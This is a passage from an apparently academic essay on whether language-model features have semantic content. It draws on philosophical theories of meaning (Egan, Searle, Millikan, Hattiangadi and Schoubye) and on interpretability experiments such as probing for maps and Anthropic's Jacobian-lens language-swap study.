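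Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven language models on Othello and compared their internal states. They report aligning these states with up to 99 percent accuracy without paired examples, and regard this as stronger evidence than probes provide. But as with the studies of convergence, similarity between the models' internal states does not by itself establish what those states are about.

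Researchers often call the Othello result a "world model". According to *MetaOthello* (2026), the field is settling on defining a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. This definition requires only a correspondence, so a model could meet it without using that correspondence. The interventions on Othello show more than the definition requires. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that they establish a board representation with a role in prediction, but denies that the phrase "world model" justifies any further claim about understanding.

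### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map in Meta's Llama-2 models. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places worldwide through each model and trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the end of its name. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and trained other probes to predict the dates of historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. They scored each probe by R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates or dates that its predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

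A high score could partly reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the model encodes. If the model encoded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates and put every place near its country's center. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained the probe with one country left out at a time. For places in the missing country, the error for the largest model rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where chance is 0.5. The probe tended to put these places in the right direction relative to others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model had learned the geometry and the probe had memorized how to convert it to human coordinates.

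Garg asked how well a program could do from spelling alone, using only short runs of letters in each name.

| Places | R² from spelling alone | R² from the largest Llama-2 model |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The world and national maps contain much that spelling does not explain. The New York score is within the margin of error of the spelling score, so it doesn't show that the model has a map of the city. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might eventually form detailed maps of cities, since their largest model had its clearest advantage on New York. Garg notes that larger models may just be better at using clues such as borough names.

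The maps that survive this check may have a simple origin. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word-vector models, which learn only how often words occur near one another. When they trained such models on Wikipedia, they could read off places and years linearly there too, and the months formed a circle. They proved that if how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, then the two main coordinates of month *m* are proportional to cos(30*m*°) and sin(30*m*°), which puts the months at equal steps around a circle. Something similar holds for places if people mention nearby ones together more often.

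The circle survived even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

These results make it unlikely that the maps are a coincidence. Geography and the calendar affect what people write, which in turn affects the vectors. However, the results also show that a model can contain a map without ever using it as a map.

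### Williams's argument about text and the world

Williams asks whether a model trained only on text can represent things outside text. He warns that the model's states might match the world only as a side effect, because they match patterns in how people use words and those patterns match the world. Karkada and colleagues have since described in detail how this could happen. For Williams, the question is whether the model exploits the correspondence with word use or the one with the world.

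Williams's main evidence for causal sensitivity is an experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick on how models name capitals. At certain layers the model adds a particular vector, and its answer changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers copied that vector into runs about other countries, it pushed the model from "China" toward "Beijing" and from "Somalia" toward "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 percent of cases. Williams thinks the model may be using a relation between vectors, the step from a country to its capital, but he calls this interpretation somewhat speculative.

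More recent work makes it more plausible that networks use such relations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) approximates activations with a formula that combines each item with its position or grammatical role. When the formula's output replaced the real activation in small networks that copied or reversed lists of numbers, the networks still gave the right answer 99.97 percent of the time. The formula also accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in three large language models' activations for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It predicts that changing the subject from one word to another shifts the activation by the same vector, whatever the rest of the sentence is.

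Success relevance is harder to establish. Williams discusses a 2023 study by Yida Chen and colleagues, who moved a model's activation for a city away from its correct position on the probe's map. The model became much worse at naming the city's country, and moving the activation closer to the correct position helped a little. Williams points out that both models had learned only to predict text, so he thinks the relevant measure of success is whether they predicted the most likely words, not whether they got the geography right. He also notes that the study did not test the rival explanation that the model was exploiting patterns of word use.

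He suggests an experiment that would. People may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. A researcher could shift a model's vectors to fit the true capitals more closely, or to fit the common word pairs, and see which change improves performance more. Performance would mean predicting text for a model trained only on text, and answering accurately for one that people had also rewarded for truthful answers. Even for the text-only model, the shift toward the true capitals might help more, because the model could work out the facts first and then adjust for a writer who is bad at geography.

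Williams concludes that learning only from text does not in principle prevent a model from representing the world, but that whether any model does so, and for which parts of the world, is an open empirical question. This seems right, though much of his argument depends on training history, and he makes one mistake about it. He says that Gurnee and Tegmark trained the language models on dates and places, but they trained only the probes.

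### Meaning as a role in inference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, doubt that meaning depends on a connection to the world. They were answering a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which an octopus listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands until it can imitate the messages. The octopus has never seen a coconut, though, and couldn't pick one out. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained on text alone cannot learn what words mean. Piantadosi and Hill object that this conclusion assumes meaning is reference, and they give many examples of meaningful expressions that refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine".

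Piantadosi and Hill also consider the term "postage stamp". A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online. Nobody has thought of every possible stamp, so the set of stamps can't be what people grasp when they understand the term. Very roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The concept depends on its connections with payment, letters and delivery, so it changed when credit cards changed what counts as payment. The example illustrates *conceptual role semantics*, the view that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, especially in inference. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as a part of this role that only some concepts have. They think a language model can learn these roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text.

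Supporters of this view cite models' success at reasoning tasks, along with similarities between the geometry of models' vectors and human judgments. The geometry is weaker evidence because the closeness of two words' vectors doesn't show which inferences the words support. Word-vector models often put "hot" and "cold" close together because they occur in similar sentences, even though the inferences they support usually contradict each other.

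Newman's problem returns here in a milder form. The relations that make up a conceptual role affect what the system infers, so they are not arbitrary like the relation between the spoons. But the same pattern of inference can fit more than one subject. Piantadosi and Hill use the equation *F* = *ma* to show how force, mass and acceleration get meaning from one another. Voltage, current and resistance are related in the same way, by *V* = *IR*. If a system knew only the form of the equation, there would be no more reason to say it was thinking about force than about voltage. Piantadosi and Hill also say that a symbol means *and* only if it interacts properly with the symbols for true and false. The electronic gate discussed earlier passes that test equally well whether it is read as *and* or as *or*.

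A defender can reply that a richer system has fewer such doubles, since forces are related to weight and friction, and voltages to batteries. Connecting a few states to the world would rule out many more. In the four-town example, once we know which vectors go with Alder, Birch and Cedar, the geometry fixes Dune's position. Piantadosi and Hill mention a study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which language models needed only a few examples to line up their structure with a real domain. Someone still has to supply the examples, though, as the researchers did in that study. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory based on inference needs links of this kind, from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat", and from the sentence to what a person does next.

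### Bruner's system of relations

The postage stamp example also fits Bruner's view that people make meaning within a culture, since understanding a stamp requires knowing something about the practices it belongs to. But a conceptual role, as Piantadosi and Hill describe it, consists of relations among one system's internal states, whereas Bruner was interested in relations among people. A stamp is valid because post offices accept it. If a clerk rejects one, the customer can argue, and the argument may change what counts as a stamp. A language model might learn every inference that people draw about stamps without helping to settle such disputes.

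Another reply to Bender and Koller is closer to Bruner's view. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. They argue that models trained on the community's writing may inherit reference in a similar way. If so, internal structure does not determine what a model refers to. Two models with the same internal relations could refer to different things, one to force and the other to voltage, because different people wrote the text they learned from.

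## The views that deny features a meaning of their own

The theories discussed so far all leave more than one candidate for what a feature means, such as *ferry* and *boat* for the invented unit. Some philosophers keep looking for a fact that would decide between them, while others conclude that a feature has no meaning of its own.

Some people deny that features have a meaning of their own because they think content is only a description that researchers apply to a mechanism for their own purposes, whether the mechanism is a computer or a brain. Others think people's words and thoughts do have meaning, but that this depends on something a language model lacks.

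### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), asks what content contributes when scientists explain abilities such as seeing and reaching. According to one theory of reaching, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. If the hand is at (2, 1) and a cup is at (5, 5), the difference is (3, 4), which the brain converts into changes in joint angles. Egan points out that a sailor could use the same subtraction to find the course from a ship to a buried treasure. The mathematics isn't specific to hands, cups or ships, and it would describe the mechanism equally well if the mechanism did a different job in another part of the brain.

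Egan therefore distinguishes two kinds of content. The mechanism's states have *mathematical content*, because describing it as subtracting treats its inputs as two vectors and its output as their difference. *Cognitive content* is what people usually mean when they talk about representation, such as the position of the cup. Egan thinks the scientific theory doesn't need cognitive content. The theory specifies the function the mechanism computes, the steps and physical states involved, and general facts about the environment, including which internal states usually occur with which outside conditions. These explain why the person succeeds in picking up the cup. Saying that one of the states represents the cup adds an "intentional gloss", an informal description that connects the mathematics with the ability people wanted to understand.

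Suppose a language model places the months around a circle, 30 degrees apart, and finds the month three after January by rotating a vector by 90 degrees. The same rotation would take one o'clock to four o'clock. On Egan's view, the rotation and the facts about which vectors occur with which words explain why the model answers "April". Saying that the starting vector means January makes the explanation easier to follow but adds nothing to it. A label on a feature, whether a researcher or another language model wrote it, would be a gloss in this sense.

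Egan's main evidence is that scientists choose which content to assign to a state according to what they want to explain. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves past it. A biologist explaining the frog's place in its environment may say that its visual state represents a fly. One explaining how the frog survives may say *food*, and one explaining how its visual system works may say *small dark moving thing*. She thinks no causal or evolutionary fact makes one of these the correct answer.

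She makes the same point with a story about a textbook. A visual mechanism tracks the edges of objects on Earth, while an identical mechanism tracks shadows on another planet, where light behaves differently. A publisher wants one edition for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers there want to know how they see edges. The mechanism itself gives no reason to choose "edge" over "edgedow", but readers on Earth find "edge" more useful.

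A gloss still has to fit the facts. Egan points out in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020) that we could interpret a system's states as stock prices only if they tracked the market, which would take a causal connection or an extraordinary coincidence. The system must also use the states in a way that contributes to the ability in question. Egan keeps the idea of error but makes it relative to that ability. If a mechanism for seeing edges responds to a shadow in dim light, it has misrepresented the shadow as an edge, even though it computed the same function as always.

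### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also explained content by the usefulness of attributing it. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described how we can predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and assuming it will act accordingly. He contrasted this intentional stance with the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts from what a thing is supposed to do. He thought that anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it really has them.

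Dennett applied the intentional stance to whole systems and didn't expect each belief to have its own internal part. He once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a useful description of how it played, although nothing in the program stated such a rule. If Dennett is right, researchers who find no feature for a belief in a language model still have no reason to deny that the model has the belief.

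Egan's glosses describe particular internal states, which she insists are real. These states have their effects whether or not anyone interprets them, so she denies that her view is a version of Dennett's. Her view is more relevant than his to interpretability research because it implies that researchers can discover features but do not discover what the features mean.

### Is content unreal, or relative to an aim?

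*Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* argues that people who treat content as a gloss agree with eliminativists that mental content does not exist, and differ only in finding it useful to talk as if it did. In *Defending Representation Realism*, Ramsey (2021) argues that views like this either misdescribe scientific practice or turn into ordinary realism or eliminativism.

Egan compares attributing content to measuring. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), Orlandi uses temperature to explain the comparison. When we say that a room is at 20°C, the number comes from our scale, but the room really has a temperature. Similarly, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we pick out a real state of that person in terms that suit us.

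The comparison works less well for error. Twenty degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, but whether the frog is wrong to snap at a pellet depends on whether its content is described as *fly* or *small dark moving thing*. Likewise, a researcher explaining how the model writes about ferries will count the ferry unit's 45 stray firings as errors, while one explaining how it handles boats in general will not. There is no answer to whether the unit was wrong until researchers choose an aim, but the facts then determine the answer, so the unit's content is not a fiction. If Egan is right, the unit has no standard of error of its own and so lacks semantic content in the sense that matters here.

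Orlandi objects that a toad's neurons may represent something even if we can't specify exactly what. Similarly, mapmakers' purposes don't create a mountain, even if it is unclear where the mountain ends. This is a good objection. A feature's content could be real but somewhat imprecise. Perhaps nothing settles whether the ferry unit means *ferry* or *boat*, but firing on a passage about inheritance tax would be an error on either interpretation.

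Orlandi also rejects Egan's argument that content cannot be essential to a state because the same kind of state could have had different content elsewhere. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tire gauge. What it measures depends on where and how people use it, but in an airplane it still measures altitude.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's conditions for content to count as part of a scientific theory, but thinks some research meets them. The content must help determine which state scientists are talking about, so that a different content would change what the system does or how it does it. The content must also be fixed by a relation in nature rather than by a researcher's convenience. His example is a 2017 study of face recognition by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. He thinks the system's own ability to discriminate and decode faces constrains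 what its states represent. Applying a similar approach to the ferry unit would mean finding out which differences between boats the later layers respond to. They might not distinguish ferries from tugs either, but that would be a fact about the model rather than the researcher.

A reader of Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026) raised the further objection that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it, so the theory may depend on the gloss from the start. Egan replied that researchers do begin with an ability described in terms of content, but that their explanation need not use such terms. This reply seems right for the frog, because we can describe a tongue hitting a fly without mentioning content. The reply is harder to apply to a language model that answers questions correctly, because whether an answer is correct depends on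 what the words mean.

### The Chinese Room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese characters, which he recognizes only by shape, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back. His answers convince them that they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor his answers. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

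Searle later stated the argument as three premises and a conclusion. Programs consist of formal operations on symbols, minds have contents, and formal operations are not enough to produce contents, so running a program is not enough to have a mind. The story about the room supports the third premise.

Critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Other critics suggested connecting the program to a robot's cameras and motors. Searle said this would only supply more symbols. He thought that brains produce understanding through their biological powers, and that a program can simulate those powers without having them, just as a simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything.

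Suppose the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room contained a language model's weights and the man did all the arithmetic by hand. His notes would contain the same activations a computer would calculate, and a researcher could find the "afraid" direction in them. The man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that these numbers represent nothing, because he isn't the part of the system that would have to understand them. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either.

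Several theories of content agree with Searle that a program is not enough for meaning. On Shea's theory, for example, the accidental model represents nothing. Searle's argument counts against the view that internal relations are sufficient for meaning, but it does not settle whether training adds what is missing.

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, don't appeal to biology. Their argument has two premises.

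1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models have no such attitudes.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they think she said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she said something false, because she meant the animal. Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. Only the speaker's intentions seem to determine which claim she is making.

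They then extend the premise to all words. A string of sounds or letters has no meaning in itself and could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker to one set of conventions. A "boot" is footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also be the trunk of a car. Intentions have limits, since a speaker in Toronto can't use "boot" to mean a car's trunk if she has no reason to expect her audience to realize it. Intentions needn't be conscious or easy to put into words. The speaker only needs to have separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and for one of them to lead her to say "bat".

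Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how the model works. They say that splitting text into tokens discards information about which units have meaning, and that the model encodes "bat" as the same vector in either sense. They also argue that a transformer, which can learn from protein sequences or brain scans as well as text, has no way to determine which kind of data it has. Finally, training teaches it to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would concern how tokens go together.

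In these models, only the starting vector for "bat" is the same in every sentence. By the later layers, the word has different activations in a sentence about a cave than in one about a baseball game, so the claim about vectors is wrong. The argument from tokens is also weak, because people read words made of letters that mean nothing individually. The argument from proteins and brain scans is weak for a similar reason, since neurons receive electrical pulses with no label to show whether they began in the eye or the ear.

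Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of intentions suggests a test. Suppose a model has one direction for "bat" the animal and another for "bat" the equipment, and that swapping them makes it write about innings instead of wings. The difference between the two directions would then help explain how the model goes on to use the word, much as Sita's concepts explain what she says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that nothing makes either direction about bats, since we can interpret a set of vectors in endless ways. This is their best point, but it is the general problem of content, which arises for neurons too. Their only answer to theories based on function is that training rewards predicting tokens, which does not settle whether training also creates functions that involve the world.

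Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model's answers seem meaningful because of how people read them. If an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like Sita's sentence, anyone who found it would read it as English, though the ant had said nothing. They think we read a chatbot's text in the same way, by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result *ersatz meaning*, and agree that people can learn from it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot mentions bats, the reader will sensibly take the word to mean the animal.

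### Reference through a speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen reject the first premise. They think a model can inherit reference from the community whose writing it learned from. In a version of their Peano example, a student named Lucy learns the name from an unreliable website, which credits Peano with proving the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. Lucy can refer to Peano even though her only belief about him is wrong, because she got the name from people who use it for him. The words in a model's training text likewise come with a history of meaningful use.

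Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Kripke concluded that people who pick up a name must intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention must be very slight, since many speakers couldn't state it, and they see no clear argument that a model lacks it. The example shows that a new intention can break the link with earlier use, but not that keeping the link requires an intention.

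Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that reference may not need intentions. They propose that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant source of the information it associates with a name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if a famous boxer of that name dominates the training data, a model telling a customer named Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a problem for a rule that gives each name a single referent. A better rule would let the conversation determine the referent, as it does when people share a name.

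Jumbly Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses two theories of language to argue that a model's outputs are meaningful. One comes from Gareth Evans, who divided the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers deal with the person or thing directly and keep the shared information about it up to date. Consumers rely on that information, as everyone now does with Aristotle. Evans's consumers are people, unlike the consumers of internal states in Millikan's theory of content. Grindrod thinks language models are consumers of every name they use, and that they depend on human producers just as people do when they talk about Aristotle. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using the name, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

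The other theory is Millikan's. She thinks that people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and that its meaning depends on this history, not on the state of mind behind each use. On Grindrod's reading, a model's words are part of that history because past uses of a word help explain why the model produces it now. The ant's trail has no such history, because it resembles a sentence only by coincidence.

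Neither theory fully deals with ambiguity, and Grindrod admits that words such as "that" need more work. He mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what people say afterwards can help determine what a word referred to. But a sentence isn't meaningless just because nothing decides between two readings of it.

Semantic internalists reject a different assumption, that a word's meaning must involve reference or the conventions of a community. They think it comes from the concept a speaker associates with the word. Piantadosi and Hill's account of conceptual roles is one such view. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the familiar problem that an electronic gate can also follow the rules for "and". A model's "and" joins propositions only if the strings on either side express propositions, and they think they have already shown that the strings don't. An internalist won't accept this, because the roles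 are supposed to give all of a system's expressions their meanings together.

### Meaningful words and meaningful states

Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever, and Grindrod defend the meaning of a model's *words*. Grindrod agrees with Butlin that learning to predict text probably does not give a model's internal states content, but thinks its outputs can be meaningful anyway. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept, although nothing inside the photocopier is about pesticides. Even if the word "ferry" in a model's output refers to ferries, the unit that helped produce it may represent nothing.

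A dog has no language, but it may have internal states that represent where its food is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion about outputs therefore doesn't imply that features lack content. But their second premise depends on claims about internal vectors, so evidence that features have content would weaken their argument. Searle's argument is about whether a whole system understands, and Dennett's stance is about what a whole system believes, but Egan's account applies directly to internal states.

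### The presupposition problem

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) asks how any physical system came to have representations. Wu is interested in internal states that are about something, that the rest of the system uses according to what they are about, and that can be wrong. They must be able to be wrong because of how the system itself is organized, not only because an outside observer judges them so. A state that merely compresses statistical patterns doesn't qualify.

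Wu argues that five major approaches to the mind fail to explain how such states first arose, because each starts with a system that already has them. The clearest example is Fodor's theory that learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis. To test the hypothesis that something counts as a ferry only if it carries passengers across water, a learner must already be able to represent passengers and water. If those representations were learned in the same way, the learner needed still earlier ones, so this kind of learning cannot explain the first representation.

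Wu acknowledges that every explanation stops somewhere, but some stopping points are worse than others. Early geneticists could use genes to explain inheritance without knowing what genes were made of, but they couldn't use the copying of genes to explain how the first thing capable of copying itself appeared. Wu also doesn't think it helps to describe only the physical states, because we would still have to explain why they count as representations.

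The argument is less convincing against teleosemantics. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, but thinks the theory also requires parts of the organism to already use a state as a guiding representation. Yet we can describe that use in purely causal terms. Suppose a mutation gives a cell a chemical that changes in the light, and the change makes the cell swim away. If light harms these cells, the ones that swim away leave more descendants, and the mechanism spreads. This explanation doesn't require the first such cell to have represented light. On Millikan's theory, its descendants have a state that has a function and can go wrong.

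Wu could reply that the cell cannot detect its own mistakes. That would exclude the cell from Wu's definition, but it might also exclude the frog, which can keep snapping at pellets. The disagreement is then about how much a state must do to count as a representation, and a theory of simple representations is not circular.

Wu's warning applies to some explanations of features. If researchers say that a direction represents ferries because later layers *interpret* it as about ferries, they have assumed the content they wanted to explain. They need to describe what the later layers do without using words like "interpret". Egan's approach doesn't avoid the issue entirely, since Wu asks what makes a system suitable for a gloss at all. Egan would say that this depends on what scientists are trying to explain, and she doesn't claim to have a general theory of what representation is.

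Wu regards language models as the first systems to perform at a high level without clearly having acquired representations of this kind. Supporting studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models did worse when the logic of a task conflicted with familiar patterns of words. Models have since improved greatly. People also reason worse about unfamiliar or implausible material, so errors like these are weak evidence that a system lacks content. Wu doesn't base the philosophical argument on these errors.

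### Bruner's place among the skeptics

Bruner also thought that meaning takes more than processing symbols, but he grounded it in culture rather than in consciousness or, as Searle did, in the biology of the brain. People in a culture make sense of events through shared stories and settle their disagreements about what those events mean.

Sita's mistake about the bat shows how this differs from Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view. They think her intention determines what she said, even though everyone around her understands something else. Bruner would have been more interested in what happens next. Someone might point out that it is a baseball bat, Sita might explain that she took it for an animal, and they would then agree on what she meant. Her intention matters in this exchange as something she can tell the others, who can accept or question it.

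This account does not rule out an artificial participant. A chatbot can explain which sense of an ambiguous word it was using, and its user can accept or dispute the explanation. It is less clear whether this amounts to taking part in a culture. Bruner's wedding guests have to live with one another afterwards, and someone who misjudges an insult may lose a friend. A chatbot may have nothing comparable to lose. Still, Grindrod allows that a model with enough influence could change how people use a name, which would give it some part in maintaining the practice as well as relying on it.

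The participant in any negotiation of meaning would be the chatbot, not one of its features. A neuron or a direction in activation space doesn't negotiate meaning, and neither does the brain state that keeps track of a hidden toy for a toddler. Bruner's requirement therefore gives us no more reason to deny semantic content to a feature than to that brain state.

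## Whether computational success can establish that features have content

Psychologists conclude that a toddler represents where a hidden toy is because this explains why the toddler reaches behind the right cushion. Interpretability researchers reason about features in much the same way, and they have the advantage that they can change the internal state and watch what happens. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

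1. A model does some task well, in a wide range of cases.
2. Interventions show that a particular feature drives the performance.
3. What the feature is about best explains when the model succeeds and when it makes mistakes.
4. So the feature has that content.

People who doubt the conclusion object at different places.

| Who objects | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Step 1 | An answer is correct only if its words mean something, and they think a model's words do not |
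| Critics of intervention methods | Step 2 | A change can have the expected effect without acting on anything the model ordinarily uses |
| Egan | Step 3 | The mechanism and its surroundings already explain the success, and content is a gloss on that explanation |
| Searle | The move to step 4 | Formal operations could produce all these results without any understanding |
| Millikan and Shea | The move to step 4, if researchers study only the finished model | Content depends on how the system came to work as it does |
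| Anyone who presses Fodor's disjunction problem | The words "that content" in step 4 | Another content may fit the results equally well |

Good performance alone is weak evidence that a model's features have content, because a system can get the right answers in an unexpected way. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to sums about a century ago. Hans knew no arithmetic and was reading unintended cues from the people around him. Grzankowski's modern example is GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence that says John and Mary went to the shops and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this answer to parts of the model that find the names, discard any name that occurs twice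 and output the one left over. Nothing in this procedure concerns giving or receiving, so someone who inferred from the right answers that the model represented Mary as the recipient would have been wrong.

Interventions are supposed to prevent this mistake. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* follows Fodor in holding that a genuine representation must have causal powers, and it treats successful interventions as direct evidence of those powers.

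### The Jacobian lens

The strongest recent evidence of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The paper looks for internal states that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, finds a direction in activation space for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later in the text.

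The calculation starts from very small changes. If a researcher slightly alters one number in an activation, the numbers in the model's final layer also change slightly. A Jacobian is a table of all these rates of change. The lens uses an average of such tables:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's activation at that position or a later one. The E stands for an average over positions and over 1,000 prompts, each 128 tokens long. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's own last step:

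lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

First "norm" rescales the numbers, then the model uses the matrix W_U to score every token in its vocabulary, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token.

The averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from a link that holds in only one context. Suppose moving along some direction raises the score for "Spanish" by 4 in one of 1,000 prompts and has no effect in the rest. The average effect is 0.004, so the direction will contribute very little to the lens. A direction that raises the score by 0.5 in every prompt has an average effect of 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that averages over as few as ten prompts worked better than earlier lenses.

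A model has more J-lens vectors than its activations have dimensions, so combining enough of them could produce almost any activation. *J-space* contains only the activations that can be built from a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. It captures at most a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations, and its contents are readable only from about a third of the way through the layers. But those contents are often informative. When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the readout, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it.

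Gurnee and colleagues compare J-space to a *global workspace*, a store of information that many brain processes can use at once. Some neuroscientists identify this workspace with conscious access. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. J-space could hold states with content even if the comparison with consciousness fails.

### Exchanging Spanish for French

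To test whether the model uses these states, Gurnee and colleagues swap the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation. Suppose an activation contains 5 units of the "Spanish" vector and 1 unit of the "French" vector. The swap leaves 1 unit of "Spanish" and 5 of "French", which is the same as adding 4 × (v_French − v_Spanish). It does not change the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors.

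In the main experiment, Claude read a short passage in Spanish that never mentioned its language. The researchers then gave Claude different tasks, with and without the swap.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
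| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, Claude's answers to the first four kinds of question followed the swap on essentially every trial. Results on the other two tasks hardly changed.

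The first four rows matter because a single change altered several different answers in matching ways. A vector that only made the model output "French" would explain the first row but not "Bonjour" or "Franc". The parts of the model that supply greetings, authors and currencies all seem to use the same state. On a theory such as Millikan's, which bases content on what makes a consumer's responses succeed, several consumers narrow down the content more than one does. The candidate content "the next word will probably be *Spanish*" would fit the naming task but none of the others. The content is still somewhat imprecise. García Márquez was Colombian but the peseta was Spain's currency, so the state might concern the Spanish language or something broader that includes the country.

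The last two rows show that something in the model besides the "Spanish" vector also carries the language of the passage, because Claude could not keep writing Spanish without some information about which language to use. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about as often during these two tasks as during the others, so a researcher who looked only at the lens readouts might have concluded that Claude was relying on the vector there too.

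The location of the other route is less clear, because Gurnee and colleagues applied this swap only at the positions of the question. Claude could still have picked up the language from its unaltered activations for the passage. Another of their experiments avoids this gap by making the change at every position. They gave Claude text whose lines all broke at about the same width, and replaced any character count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. When asked how many characters a line had, Claude said 65 instead of 46, and when asked for the first letter of that number, it said S instead of F. But when it continued the text, it broke the lines in the same places as before. The same information evidently has at least two vehicles, which Claude uses for different things.

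After the language swap, the model describes the passage as French but continues it in Spanish. This makes it hard to say what "the model" represents. That is less of a problem if content belongs to particular states, since one state can misrepresent the passage while another represents it correctly. Gurnee and colleagues compare such cases to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual system report seeing nothing but can guess where an object is better than chance.

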